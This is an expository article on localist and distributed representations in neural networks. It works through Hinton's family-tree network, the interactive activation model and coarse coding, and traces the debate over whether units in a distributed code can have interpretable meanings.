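# Distributed and localist representation in neural networks, and whether a distributed code can have meaningful units

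## What it means for a unit in a network to represent something

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple, connected computing elements, called units, loosely modeled on nerve cells. Psychologists build such networks as models of reading, memory and recognition, and engineers build them to classify images or produce text. In either case, something in the network has to represent the words, animals or faces it deals with. A localist representation gives each of these its own unit, while a distributed representation uses a pattern across many units, each of which also takes part in the patterns for many other things. Researchers still dispute the exact terms of this distinction, which is central to connectionism, the approach in cognitive science that explains thought by how such networks work.

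### Units, weights and patterns of activity

The usual name for one element is a unit. At any moment a unit has a single number, its activity. Each connection between two units has a weight, which may be positive (activity in the first unit raises activity in the second) or negative (it lowers it). Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, used a rule that is still typical. A unit *j* first adds up what arrives from the units below it, each activity $y_i$ multiplied by the weight $w_{ji}$ on its connection, and then squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

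$$x_j = \sum_i y_i w_{ji}, \qquad y_j = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x_j}}$$

Suppose two fully active units feed a third through weights of +2 and −1. The third unit's total input is 1, which gives it an activity of about 0.73. Switching off the unit with the negative weight raises that activity to 0.88, while switching off the other unit instead lowers it to 0.27.

Units usually come in layers. The experimenter or the outside world sets the activity of the input units, and the activity of the output units is the network's output. One or more hidden layers lie between them. In a network that learns, nobody decides beforehand what a hidden unit should respond to. That depends on the weights, which training sets by repeatedly comparing the actual output with the desired one and changing every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. The activities of all the units in a layer at one moment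 form a pattern of activity, which for a layer of six units is a list of six numbers.

Confusion between a network's weights and its activity has muddied the debate about representation. Plaut and McClelland corrected a critic on this point in *Locating Object Knowledge in the Brain* (2010), explaining that a network's weights hold what it has learned, while its pattern of activity represents the current input. A network that has learned about chimpanzees contains no chimpanzee pattern while it is processing an onion, but its weights will produce that pattern again when the right input arrives.

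Hinton's 1986 network shows all of this and is small enough to inspect. He drew two family trees of the same shape, one with twelve English people and one with twelve Italians, and trained the network to complete facts about them. Given "Colin" and "has-aunt", for example, it had to activate the output units for Colin's two aunts. The input layer had one unit for each of the 24 people, so every pair of people was equally similar in the input. These units fed a hidden group of only six, so the network had to code each person as a pattern of activity across those six units. The trees contain 104 facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of them for 1,500 passes and held back four as a test. One trained network got all four right, and a second, started from different random weights, got three.

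He then looked at the weights into the six hidden units. The first unit separated the English from the Italians. Another coded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another coded the branch of the family. Nothing in the input specified nationality, generation or branch. The units came to track them because those distinctions make the facts easier to predict. None of the six coded sex, probably because words like "aunt" already determine the sex of the answer.

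To avoid awkward questions about what a network understands, such as whether the second unit "meant" generation, Hinton suggested listing the people for whom a unit is active. On this view, a unit divides the people into those who activate it and those who don't, though graded activity blurs the border. A good set of units is one whose divisions help to express the regularities of the domain. Most of the later argument relies on no richer notion of representation than this. A unit is interpretable when its division matches a concept that people can state, such as "Italian".

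### Four apes in two codes

In the same year, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart described the two basic schemes side by side in *Distributed Representations*. Their chapter became a founding text of parallel distributed processing (PDP), the school of connectionist modelling that Rumelhart, McClelland and colleagues established. Its running example is about which apes in a group like onions. The table gives an invented code of each kind for four of the apes, with 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one.

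| Animal | One unit per animal (4 units) | Pattern over shared units (7 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| Gorilla | 0 1 0 0 | 1 1 0 0 1 1 0 |
| Gibbon | 0 0 1 0 | 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Orangutan | 0 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 1 0 1 1 |

In the left-hand code, the active unit identifies the animal. Identifying one of the four apes in the right-hand code takes at least two units together, because the first unit is active for all four and each of the others is active for two.

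The codes behave differently when the network learns something. Suppose we add a unit for "likes onions" that sums its weighted inputs, with all its weights starting at zero. We store the fact that chimpanzees like onions by raising the weights from the active units equally until the sum is 1. In the left-hand code, only the weight from the chimpanzee unit changes, and the sum for gorillas stays at 0. In the right-hand code, four weights rise to 0.25 each. The gorilla pattern shares two of those four units, so the sum for gorillas rises to 0.5, although the network has not been trained on any facts about gorillas. We then add the facts that gibbons and orangutans do not like onions, and cycle through all three facts, correcting the weights from the active units equally each time, until the sums are right for all three. In the right-hand code, the sum for gorillas then drops to 0.25.

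This is the behaviour that Hinton and colleagues wanted. Someone who hears that chimpanzees like onions will think it likelier that gorillas do too. If they then hear that the other two apes don't, they will think it less likely, though perhaps still likelier than at first. A localist network can imitate this, but it needs an extra mechanism, such as letting activity spread from the chimpanzee unit to the units for similar animals. The distributed code doesn't need one, because similar animals have overlapping patterns. Hinton and colleagues add that part of the pattern has to be the same for every ape, so that facts about apes in general can be linked to that part. In the invented code, the first unit is the shared part.

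In his teaching slides, *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton grants that the localist scheme is easy to understand, program by hand and learn. But he objects that it wastes units wherever things are made of recurring parts. A big yellow Volkswagen would need its own unit, and it is unclear how that unit would relate to the ones for "big", "yellow" and "Volkswagen".

### The interactive activation model

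Both sides of the later argument refer to a small network from 1981, described in *An Interactive Activation Model of Context Effects in Letter Perception*. McClelland and Rumelhart (1981) built it to explain why people identify a letter that is flashed briefly and then covered by a patterned mask more accurately when it appears in a word than when it appears in a random string or alone. Guessing does not explain the difference, because in the key experiment people chose between two letters that would both have completed a word.

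The model reads four-letter words and has three levels of units, called nodes. The lowest level detects strokes, such as a horizontal line across the top, at each of the four positions. The middle level has one unit for each letter at each position, so a T at the start of a word and a T at the end activate different units. The top level has one unit for each of 1,179 English words.

When the network is shown the word TIME, the strokes of the T excite the unit for *t* in first position and inhibit the units for letters that lack those strokes. Inhibition is thirty times as strong as excitation, so one conflicting stroke is enough to rule a letter out. The same happens at the other positions, and the units for *i*, *m* and *e* also become active. Each active letter unit then excites the units for words that have that letter in that position, with a weight of 0.07, and inhibits all other word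 units, with a weight of 0.04. If the four letter units are fully active, the unit for *time* receives 4 × 0.07 = 0.28. The unit for *tide* matches in three positions and receives 3 × 0.07 − 0.04 = 0.17. The unit for *tale* matches in two and receives 0.06, while the unit for *talk* matches in one and receives −0.05, a net inhibition.

The activity of several word units therefore starts to rise at once. Active word units inhibit each other with a weight of 0.21, so the one with the most support soon suppresses the rest. They also send excitation back to the units for their own letters, with a weight of 0.30. This feedback is the model's explanation of the laboratory result. The unit for *time* supports *m*, which therefore becomes more active within TIME than it would alone. At each small step of the computation, a unit's activity moves 7 per cent of the way back toward its resting level.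 The net input also raises or lowers the activity, by less and less as it nears a ceiling of 1 or a floor of −0.2.

McClelland and Rumelhart's own example used WORK, with the last letter half hidden so that its visible strokes fitted both K and R. The activation of the unit for *work* rose to 0.8, while that of the unit for *word* rose at first and then fell below its resting level. Feedback from the *work* unit raised the activation of the *k* unit well above that of the *r* unit, though the strokes favoured neither letter. The same would happen with TIME if the bottom bar of the E went undetected, because F would also fit the remaining strokes but TIMF is not a word.

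This model does not learn. The authors specified its connections, searched for weights that would reproduce the experimental findings, and labeled every unit themselves. They also said that they did not intend the units to correspond to individual nerve cells. Plaut and McClelland locate the model's knowledge of words in the connections between each word unit and its letters. If the unit for *time* were deleted, the model would no longer treat *time* as a word.

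### When a hidden unit stands for "plural"

We learn little about what a unit represents from the label a designer gives it. The harder case is a hidden unit that nobody labelled but that, after training, stands for something people have a word for. Hinton's generation unit was an early example, and researchers have since found others in much larger networks.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied a network that reads text word by word and predicts the next word. It had two hidden layers of 650 units. They silenced the units one at a time and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form the higher probability in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. Silencing unit 776 cut accuracy on these sentences from 92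 to 48 per cent, about chance level, but did no comparable damage when the subject was singular. Unit 988 played the corresponding role for singular subjects. Lakretz and colleagues call the pair "grandmother" cells, after the neuroscientists' nickname for a cell that codes for one particular thing, such as one's grandmother. In simple sentences, though, silencing any single unit had little effect. The network also encoded number across other units. With 776 and 988 left out of the analysis, the remaining activity still carried the subject's number for several words, until the next noun overwrote it.

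Evidence from newer language models is equally mixed. According to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a single unit often responds to diverse and seemingly unrelated inputs. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, therefore looked for "plural noun" in weighted combinations of units. They found such combinations in the small model Pythia-70M, and removing them from plural nouns made the model produce singular verbs. Yet Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, worked with individual units in the far larger Llama 3.1 8B and needed only about 200 of them to reproduce its choice between singular and plural verbs almost perfectly. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, and rescaling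 one unit changed its answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

The same issue arises for cells in the brain. In *A theory of the brain*, Roy (2012) collects reports of single cells in the human temporal lobe that respond selectively to faces, animals or houses. He counts any cell with a meaning of its own as localist.

Hinton and Roy disagree about whether a network can still be distributed if a hidden unit stands for something like "plural" or "face". In his slides, Hinton considers the argument that each neuron must represent something, so every representation must be local. He answers that "distributed" describes a many-to-many relation between units and concepts, which still allows each unit to represent something. Roy argues that a code is localist if its units are interpretable.

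The choice between these answers determines what recordings from single units can prove. On Roy's reading, each new face cell or plural unit is evidence against distributed coding. If distributed codes can contain interpretable units, the same finding is compatible with both schemes, and an experimenter must also show, for example, that no other unit helps to represent the face. A one-to-one match between units and concepts would also be useful in practice. Bau (2024) explains in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that one could then list everything a network represents by going through its units, and that without this match it is unclear even how to identify the concepts.

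The answer also affects an older dispute between connectionism and classical theories, which hold that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules. LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations* reports that many people take distributed codes as the mark of connectionism and local codes as the mark of classical theories. *Why distributed representation is inherently non-symbolic* states its position in its title, though its abstract acknowledges that many researchers see distribution as merely a matter of implementation. Hinton and colleagues leaned toward the implementation view in 1986. They wrote that it was wrong to treat distributed representations as an alternative to symbolic schemes such as semantic networks, and more fruitful to see them as one way of building such schemes in parallel hardware, with some unexpected properties of their own.

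## The 1986 definition and what it excludes

Hinton and Roy's disagreement about what an interpretable unit proves is an argument over the term "distributed representation", which Hinton had helped to define. In their 1986 chapter, Hinton and colleagues start with a network and "some entities to be represented". A local representation gives each entity its own unit. A distributed representation has to meet two conditions, called here the pattern clause and the sharing clause. The pattern clause requires each entity to correspond to "a pattern of activity distributed over many computing elements". The sharing clause requires each unit to be "involved in representing many different entities".

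A code can meet one condition and fail the other. If chimpanzees have five units of their own and gorillas have another five, each animal is a pattern over several units, but no unit helps represent both. If a single unit represents every ape, with an activity of 0.2 for a chimpanzee, 0.4 for a gorilla and so on, that unit helps represent many entities, but no entity is a pattern over several units. Hinton and colleagues also have a separate reason to reject this second code, since a unit with infinitely precise activity could hold an infinite amount of information. They mostly assume units that are either on or off. They don't say how many units count as "many".

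Neither clause of the 1986 definition concerns whether a unit can be interpreted. In the invented seven-unit code for four apes, the second unit is active for the chimpanzee and the gorilla, which live in Africa, and the seventh for the gibbon and the orangutan, which live in Asia. Those two units are easy to name. The third is active for the chimpanzee and the gibbon and has no obvious name. All three fit the definition equally well, because each helps to represent two apes and each ape is a pattern of four active units. Finding a good name for the third unit would not make the code any less distributed.

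### What the authors let a unit stand for

Most units in the chapter's examples stand for something describable, which Hinton and colleagues call a "microfeature". Each active unit represents a microfeature of the item, and the weights store what they call "microinferences", which are plausible guesses from some microfeatures to others.

For items such as words, they describe a distributed code in which each unit stands for a set of items, and the active units together identify the one item that belongs to all their sets. They advise choosing sets so that membership in one implies something about membership in others, because the weights can then express that regularity. A designer who follows this advice will often end up with sets that people already have names for.

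Their smallest example is a language of three-letter strings. The first letter is *w* or *l*, the second is *i* or *e*, and the third is *g* or one other consonant. Only *wig* and *leg* are words, and a single decision unit must fire only for those two. If the network has one unit for each letter in each position, every string produces its own pattern, but no set of weights makes the decision unit respond correctly to all of them. Together, *wig* and *leg* use *w*, *l*, *i* and *e* once each and *g* twice, and so do the nonwords *weg* and *lig*. The summed input from the two words therefore always equals the summed input from the two nonwords, so the decision unit cannot have both words above its threshold and both nonwords below it.

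Units for the pairs *wi* and *le* solve the problem. Each pair unit and the unit for *g* connect to the decision unit with a weight of 1, and the decision unit has a threshold of 1.5. *Wig* and *leg* then each give the decision unit a total input of 2, and every other string gives it 1 or 0.

Hinton and colleagues present both the single-letter code and the code with pairs as distributed schemes, of which only the second works. They count only the third network in their comparison, which has a unit for each word, as local. Yet a unit in the single-letter code can stand for "*w* in first position", which is about as clear a meaning as a unit could have.

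In his 1986 paper on family trees, Hinton links distributed codes to the theory that a concept is a set of features. A network can implement that theory, he writes, by "assigning a unit to each feature" and making each concept a stable pattern over the whole network. He also describes units that combine a feature with a role in a proposition, such as one that might be active only when the agent, the person acting, is male.

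The chapter's companion texts are less uniform. In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, which contains the chapter, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) describe distributed representations as those in which units represent "small, feature-like entities", so that the pattern as a whole is the meaningful level of analysis. This is the closest the founding texts come to the later condition that a unit should mean nothing by itself. But a unit that represents a small, feature-like entity still represents something, and Rumelhart and McClelland contrast these representations with systems in which one unit represents an entire concept.

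In the opening chapter of the same volume, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton write that units may "correspond to conceptual primitives, or they may have no particular meaning as individuals". A year earlier, in *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) wrote that they sometimes thought of units as representational primitives, but that units need not be primitives, since even a simple feature such as having a particular colour might be a pattern over several units.

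Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, quotes the remark about conceptual primitives while arguing that we have no good reason to assign contents to the individual units of a trained network. Duede also considers the idea that each unit stands for a set of items, and objects that it makes networks look local rather than distributed. This objection is mistaken under the 1986 definition, because a unit that stands for a set helps to represent every member of the set, and it takes several such units to single out one member. Duede's better objection is that anyone who reads a trained network this way assumes that its units have specifiable contents, which is what needs to be shown. The 1986 definition doesn't answer this objection, because it allows units to have describable contents but doesn't guarantee that training will produce such units.

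### The handle

The boundary between the two schemes is also less sharp than the two clauses suggest. Hinton and colleagues concede that distributed codes are hard to separate from local codes in which activity spreads to the units for similar concepts, because in both cases activating one concept leaves many units active. They write that the distinction "almost completely disappears" in some models, and give as an example a network that McClelland described in 1981.

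That network stores facts about 27 members of two fictional gangs, the Jets and the Sharks. Each man has his own unit, with excitatory connections to and from the units for his name, gang, age group, education, marital status and occupation. When the name unit for Lance becomes active, it activates Lance's own unit, which activates the units for his properties. Those units excite the units of other men who share the properties. In one simulation, the network lacked the information that Lance was a burglar. The units of the men most like him became partly active, and because those men were all burglars, their units together filled in the missing occupation. A unit that belongs to one man thus contributes to what the network retrieves about another, which comes close to satisfying the sharing clause.

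According to Hinton and colleagues, the main remaining difference is that the local scheme has one particular unit that acts as a "handle" for the concept. A handle makes it easier to attach arbitrary properties, such as a name, and easier for the theorist who built the network to know what its parts stand for. Hinton and colleagues treat this ease of interpretation as a convenience and are suspicious of it, warning that the theorist's sense of understanding the network may be an illusion if its behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

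### Coarse coding

Hinton and colleagues' best-known argument for distributed codes concerns a network that has to record the position of a dot on a plane with on-off units. A local code divides the plane into small, separate zones and gives each zone a unit. With 100 units, the zones form a ten-by-ten grid, so a dot that moves straight across the plane produces only ten different codes. They measure accuracy by the number of different codes along a line of fixed length. For the local code, accuracy grows with the square root of the number of units, and in a space of *k* dimensions it grows only with the *k*th root.

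A code with fewer units would use 50 for horizontal position and 50 for vertical position, which gives 50 steps in each direction. It fails when two dots appear at once, because two units are then active in each group and nothing indicates which horizontal position goes with which vertical one. Hinton and colleagues call this the binding problem.

Their own proposal is to make the zones large and let them overlap. Each of *n* units has a circular zone of radius *r*, and the centres of the circles are scattered at random over the plane. The dot activates every unit whose circle contains it, so the code changes whenever the dot crosses the edge of a circle. A straight line passes through every circle whose centre lies within a distance *r* of it, so the centres of the circles it crosses lie in a strip of width 2*r*.

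If a dot moves straight across a square with sides of length 1 that contains 100 circles of radius 0.2, about 40 of the circles have centres within 0.2 of its path. The dot enters and leaves each of those circles, so its code changes about 80 times, ignoring effects at the square's borders. With circles of radius 0.1, the code would change only about 40 times, so the larger circles locate the dot more accurately.

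In *k* dimensions the strip becomes a cylinder, and its cross-section has *k* − 1 dimensions. The accuracy *a* is therefore

$$a \propto n\,r^{k-1}$$

Hinton and colleagues apply this to a short edge in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to specify. Doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 2⁵, or 32. Doubling the accuracy of a local code in the same space would take 2⁶, or 64, times as many units.

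The gain comes from activating each unit more often. A unit that is active with probability *p* conveys an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, with a maximum of one bit at *p* = ½. In the ten-by-ten grid, each unit is active for one position in a hundred and conveys about 0.08 bits. A unit whose circle has a radius of 0.2 is active over about an eighth of the square and conveys about 0.55 bits.

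Hinton and colleagues write that in such a code "each active unit is less specific in its meaning," while the combination is far more specific. The units they describe still have meaning, since one can draw the circle to which a given unit responds.

They list several limits of coarse coding. It works only if few features are present at once. When dots crowd together, each circle contains several of them, and the active units no longer show which combination is there. As a rule of thumb, the circles should be about as wide as the distance between dots that appear at the same time. Neighbouring dots also activate nearly the same units, so they have nearly the same effects on the rest of the network. The code is therefore useful only where the right response to a dot is roughly the average of the right responses to its neighbours. That usually holds for positions in space, at a fine enough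 scale.

### Words as intersections of sets

Words with similar spellings often have unrelated meanings. A network that reads *cat* and *cot*, for example, has to map two similar inputs to quite different meanings. Using one unit per word seems the obvious solution, since each word can then have any meaning without affecting the others. Hinton and colleagues chose this task because local units seem most helpful there.

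Their network has three layers. Units in the bottom layer stand for letters in particular positions, and units in the top layer stand for features of meaning, called sememes, such as "animal". Each unit in the middle layer responds to a set of words that a simple test on the letters can identify, such as words that end in *-at*. Words that mean "nice" could not form such a set, because no simple test on the letters identifies them.

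Suppose *cat* belongs to three sets: words that begin with *ca-*, words that end in *-at*, and words with *c* first and *t* last. Each active word-set unit excites every sememe unit whose sememe is in the meaning of any word in its set. A sememe unit becomes active only if all the active word-set units excite it. The "animal" unit becomes active because *cat* is in all three sets. The *-at* unit excites "worn on the head" because its set contains *hat*, and the *ca-* unit does so because its set contains *cap*. "Worn on the head" stays inactive only because the third set, with words like *cot* and *cut*, contains no headgear.

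How often will a wrong sememe slip through? Let *p* be the proportion of words whose meaning includes the sememe, *w* the number of words in each set, and *u* the number of word-set units that a word activates. A set fails to support the wrong sememe only if none of its other *w* − 1 words has it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^(*w* − 1) if the meanings are independent. For the sememe to become active, all *u* sets must support it. The probability of that is

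$$f = \left[\,1 - (1-p)^{\,w-1}\right]^{u}$$

With *p* = 0.01, *w* = 40 and *u* = 20, the chance that one set supports the wrong sememe is 1 − 0.99³⁹, or about 0.32. The chance that all 20 sets do is 0.32427²⁰, or about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the network had 1,000 sememe units, it would produce a wrong sememe about once in six million words.

In the next table, *w* stays at 40 and the other two quantities vary. Each word belongs to *u* sets and each set contains *w* words, so the vocabulary has *w*/*u* words per word-set unit.

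| Word-set units active per word (*u*) | Words in the vocabulary per word-set unit | False-positive probability, *p* = 0.01 | False-positive probability, *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 0.0036 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.85 |
| 20 | 2 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.72 |
| 40 | 1 | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.52 |

When sememes are rare, the network makes almost no mistakes even with half or a quarter as many middle units as words, but when sememes occur in a tenth of all words, the simple rule is useless. The local code is the special case *w* = 1, in which each set contains a single word and *f* is zero regardless of the other values.

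Hinton and colleagues also trained a small network of this kind, with 30 letter units, 20 word-set units and 30 sememe units. It learned 20 three-letter words, each with a random meaning in which every sememe had a probability of 0.2. The threshold rule would do badly at that density. A network with as many word-set units as words has *u* equal to *w* on average, and if both were 10, the formula would give a false-positive probability of 0.24. The trained network nevertheless produced the exact meaning 99.9 per cent of the time. Training had adjusted individual weights to prevent frequent errors, and connections among the sememe units pulled a nearly correct pattern toward a familiar one, neither of which the formula takes into account.

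The experimenters then removed single word-set units. A localist network, such as the interactive activation model, would lose a word if one of its word units were removed. In this network, removing a unit typically made several words slightly less reliable. In 10,000 tests with a unit missing, the network produced the wrong meaning 140 times, and 83 of those wrong meanings exactly matched another word's. In those cases, the connections among the sememe units that normally clean up a pattern had completed the wrong one. Hinton and colleagues compare this with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder after brain damage in which a patient who sees the word *peach* may say "apricot".

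In another experiment, Hinton and colleagues added random noise to every connection of the word-set units, which cut accuracy from 99.3 to 64.3 per cent. With retraining, the network recovered much faster than it had first learned. Words left out of the retraining also improved, even though their random meanings had nothing to do with those of the retrained words. The same weights store all the words, so removing noise for some of them helps the rest. A network with a separate unit for each word would not recover in this way. Hinton and colleagues call the effect "a qualitative signature of distributed representations", and an experimenter can look for it without knowing what any unit means.

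### The family-tree network

In the worked examples, the designers chose what the units would stand for. The network that Hinton trained on two family trees is a harder case, because several of its hidden units turned out to have clear meanings that nobody had chosen.

Besides the 24 input units for people and the six hidden units they feed, the network has 12 input units for relationships, from father and mother to nephew and niece, which feed a second group of six hidden units. Both groups feed a central layer of 12 units. That layer feeds another layer of six, which feeds 24 output units, one for each possible answer. After training, for the facts in the training set, the output units for correct answers all had activities above 0.8, and those for wrong answers all had activities below 0.2.

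Simple association cannot explain the network's success on the questions Hinton held back. In training, the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one, so a method that relied on direct correlations between input and output would have favored a wrong answer.

Hinton attributes the success to what the hidden units encode. If the first person is old and the relationship, such as "has-husband", joins people of the same age, then the second person must be old too. This inference applies to many facts, but the network can use it only if the first person's code makes age available. Hinton writes that it is "sensible to dedicate a unit to a feature like old" because useful inferences depend on that feature. Random patterns would distinguish the people just as well but would not support such inferences.

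*Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, written in 1986 by one of the definition's three authors, recommends dedicating a unit to a nameable feature. This makes it very hard to read the definition as a ban on interpretable units.

The trained network learned a similar code by itself, with units for nationality, generation and branch of the family. Each unit responds to many people, and identifying one person takes several units, so both clauses of the definition hold. Apart from the nationality unit, most units respond in the same way whether a person is English or Italian. An English person and the Italian at the same place in the other tree therefore have very similar patterns, and what the network learns about one family carries over to the other. Because of this overlap, the network also slightly activated the output unit for the counterpart in the wrong family during testing.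 One of the six relationship units was also specialized, and only predicted the sex of the answer.

The evidence is limited because Hinton described only three of the six person units, so the layer may well contain both kinds of unit that the opening chapter allows for. He also shrank every weight by 0.2 per cent after each update to make the weights easier to interpret. Only weights that keep reducing the error then stay large, which may have made the nationality unit easier to recognise.

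The shrinking, however, favors splitting a distinction between units over putting it into a single unit, because it works like a penalty on the squares of the weights. One unit with a weight of *w* incurs a penalty of *w*², while two units with weights of 0.5*w* incur a total of 0.5*w*². Hinton noted that, for this reason, the procedure sometimes caused two units to develop very similar weights.

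### What the definition excludes

The definition clearly excludes the input layer of the same network. Each person activates only one of the 24 units, and each unit is active for only one person, so neither clause of the definition holds. The 24 output units are local in the same way. A layer between them has no unit dedicated to Colin or to either of his aunts, and it is distributed even though one of its units separates the English from the Italians.

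Hinton and colleagues object to dedicated units on practical grounds. Adding a concept to a network that uses them requires deciding when a new concept is needed, and then finding a spare unit with suitable connections. In a network of a million units, each connected at random to 10,000 others, the chance that a given unit is connected to six particular units is 0.01⁶, or one in a trillion. The chance that any of the million units is connected to all six is about one in a million. A distributed code needs no spare unit, because small changes to many existing weights can create a new stable pattern. It can also split one concept into two gradually.

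Hinton and colleagues write that a brain or a network can have separate modules for mental images and sentence structures, and use distributed codes inside each one. To store the fact that chimpanzees like onions, a network has to represent the chimpanzee and the onion at once, which would be hard if they were alternative patterns over the same units. Hinton and colleagues therefore use one group of units for whoever does the liking and another for the thing liked, and represent the chimpanzee and the onion as patterns within those groups.

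Whether the definition excludes a code depends on which entities the code is taken to represent. If the entities are the 24 people, the nationality unit is one shared part of a distributed code. If they are the two nationalities, a single unit largely distinguishes them, and neither is clearly a pattern over many units. The same applies to the plural unit that Lakretz and colleagues found in a language model. As a code for nouns, a layer with a separate unit for each noun would not meet the definition, but a layer with one unit for "plural" can, as long as each noun is a pattern over many units and those units help to represent many other nouns.

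## The added condition that single units mean nothing

The 1986 definition leaves open whether a single unit can be interpreted. In a 1995 handbook entry, *Localized versus distributed representations*, the vision neuroscientist Simon Thorpe wrote that one can interpret the units of a local code directly. In a distributed code, he wrote, "individual units cannot be interpreted without knowing the state of other units", which is the no-meaning condition.

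In the same year, Jeffrey Elman's *Language as a Dynamical System* made a milder claim that allows exceptions. Elman trained networks to predict the next word of a sentence, and remarked that because their representations were distributed, looking at single hidden units "typically" gave no interpretable information. He instead averaged the pattern across the whole hidden layer for each of 29 words, grouped the averages by similarity, and found that nouns separated from verbs and animate nouns from inanimate ones.

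Tony Plate went furthest in his encyclopedia entry *Distributed Representations* (2002), where he made what had been a remark about distributed codes part of the term's meaning. He restated the two clauses from 1986 as what researchers generally accept, then added "another equivalent property", citing Thorpe: the meaning of activity on one neuron depends on the activity of others, so nobody can interpret it in isolation.

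Roy quotes all three statements and treats the condition as the only difference between the two schemes. A comment thread on Lifeboat Foundation's *Response to Plaut and McClelland in the story* (2012) shows why he needs the condition. A reader complained that no finding could refute the definition of distributed representation, because it doesn't constrain what the patterns look like. Roy replied with Plate's passage, under which any cell with a clear meaning is a counterexample.

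### What connectionists said about their own units

Some connectionists described units in roughly Thorpe's terms. In 2001 O'Reilly and Busby wrote in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations* that each unit in such a representation encodes a "possibly-difficult to describe amalgam of input features". They hedged with "possibly", as Elman did with "typically", and cited the 1986 chapter for this description, although its definition contains no such condition.

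O'Reilly and Busby's own network supports this qualification. Its input was two objects on a four-by-four grid, and it answered questions about what they were, where they were and how they were related. After training, many of its 200 hidden units responded to mixtures of object, location and relationship. Others coded location regardless of the object, or object features regardless of location. O'Reilly and Busby don't report how many units were of each kind, but they present the whole layer as distributed.

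Plaut and McClelland deny that the PDP approach includes any such claim. They write that it "takes no specific stance" on how many units represent an entity or on the similarity of the entities to which one unit responds. They think training and the task determine both. Similarity is relevant because they equate an interpretable unit with one that responds to related things. A unit adds up weighted inputs, so if it responds to one pattern, it will tend to respond to similar ones. That tendency weakens in tasks such as recognising words or faces, where similar inputs need different outputs and the weights must grow large to keep them apart.

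Plaut and McClelland were answering the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers, who had cited several researchers for the view that PDP is committed to codes in which many units are active and each responds to unrelated things. In a footnote, they observe that most of these researchers, including Thorpe, favour localist representations. The other two, Elman and the connectionist theorist Paul Smolensky, hold only that interpretability is irrelevant to the approach. This is a fair point about who promoted the strict version, but the condition did not come only from opponents, since Rumelhart and McClelland had themselves called the whole pattern the meaningful level of analysis.

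### Plate's equivalence on two units

The condition might still follow from the 1986 clauses, as Plate's word "equivalent" implies. A very small code is enough to check this. The table shows two ways of coding four items with two on-off units, both using the same four patterns.

| Item | Code A (unit 1, unit 2) | Code B (unit 1, unit 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | 1 1 | 1 1 |
| Red square | 1 0 | 0 1 |
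| Blue circle | 0 1 | 0 0 |
| Blue square | 0 0 | 1 0 |

In both codes, it takes two units to identify an item, and each unit is on for two items. In code A, unit 1 means "red" whether unit 2 is on or off. In code B, unit 1 is on for the red circle and the blue square, so its activity indicates a shape only in combination with unit 2. If unit 2 is on, an active unit 1 indicates a circle, and if unit 2 is off, it indicates a square. This is the dependence Thorpe described, and only code B has it. Since both codes have the same number of units per item and items per unit, those numbers cannot entail the condition that single units mean nothing.

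Information measures also distinguish the two codes. If the four items are equally likely, then in either code unit 1 supplies one bit about which item is present. In code A that bit is entirely about colour, whereas in code B unit 1 alone supplies no information about colour and none about shape.

There are 24 ways to assign the four patterns to the four items, and all 24 codes have the same counts. A unit that is on for two items can split the four by colour, by shape, or in the odd way that unit 1 does in code B. The two units must make different splits, because otherwise some items would share a pattern. At least one unit therefore always follows colour or shape, which gives it an easy reading. In eight of the codes both units follow one of these, and in the other sixteen only one does.

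Larger sets do allow such codes. If the shapes also come large and small, three units can identify all eight items without any unit tracking one property on its own. The first is on for red circles and blue squares, the second for large circles and small squares, and the third for items with exactly one or all three of the properties red, circular and large.

Plate explains the pattern clause as requiring more than one *active* neuron, and the two-unit codes don't meet this requirement for every item. In code A, for example, the blue square has no active units. We can fix this by adding two units, each the opposite of one of the first two. Every item then has two active units out of four, every unit is on for two items, and the units of code A mean "red", "circle", "blue" and "square".

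The no-meaning condition does imply the clauses. If an entity had a unit to itself, one could interpret that unit without looking at any other. A code in which no unit can be interpreted alone must therefore spread entities over several units and share those units among entities. The condition is stronger than the clauses because it also excludes some codes that they allow.

In *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition*, Spratling and Johnson (2004) reject the condition. They argue that it is at worst incorrect, because distributed codes whose units stand for meaningful parts of a stimulus are common. They consider it arbitrary at best, because we could make a distributed code local by inventing words for whatever its units respond to, without changing the network.

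The first objection is right, and code A is an example. The second goes a little too far. If we coined a word for "red circle or blue square", unit 1 of code B would have a name, but the unit alone would still carry no information about colour or shape. A network that had to sort items by either property would gain nothing from using only that unit. The difference between the codes is real, but it depends on which properties matter.

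It can also depend on which items are in the set. Spratling and Johnson's standard example of a distributed representation is ASCII, which codes each character as a string of bits. In the seven-bit version, capital A is 1000001 and small a is 1100001. For letters, a 1 in the second bit means "lower case". But the digit 7, 0110111, also has a 1 there, and digits have no case. A reader therefore has to check the first bit before interpreting the second, unless all the characters are letters.

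Some cells in the rodent hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire when the animal is in a particular place. Plaut and McClelland point out that the same cell can respond to completely different places in two very similar environments. To work out where the animal is, an observer needs to know which environment it is in as well as whether the cell is firing.

### Identifying an entity and having a content

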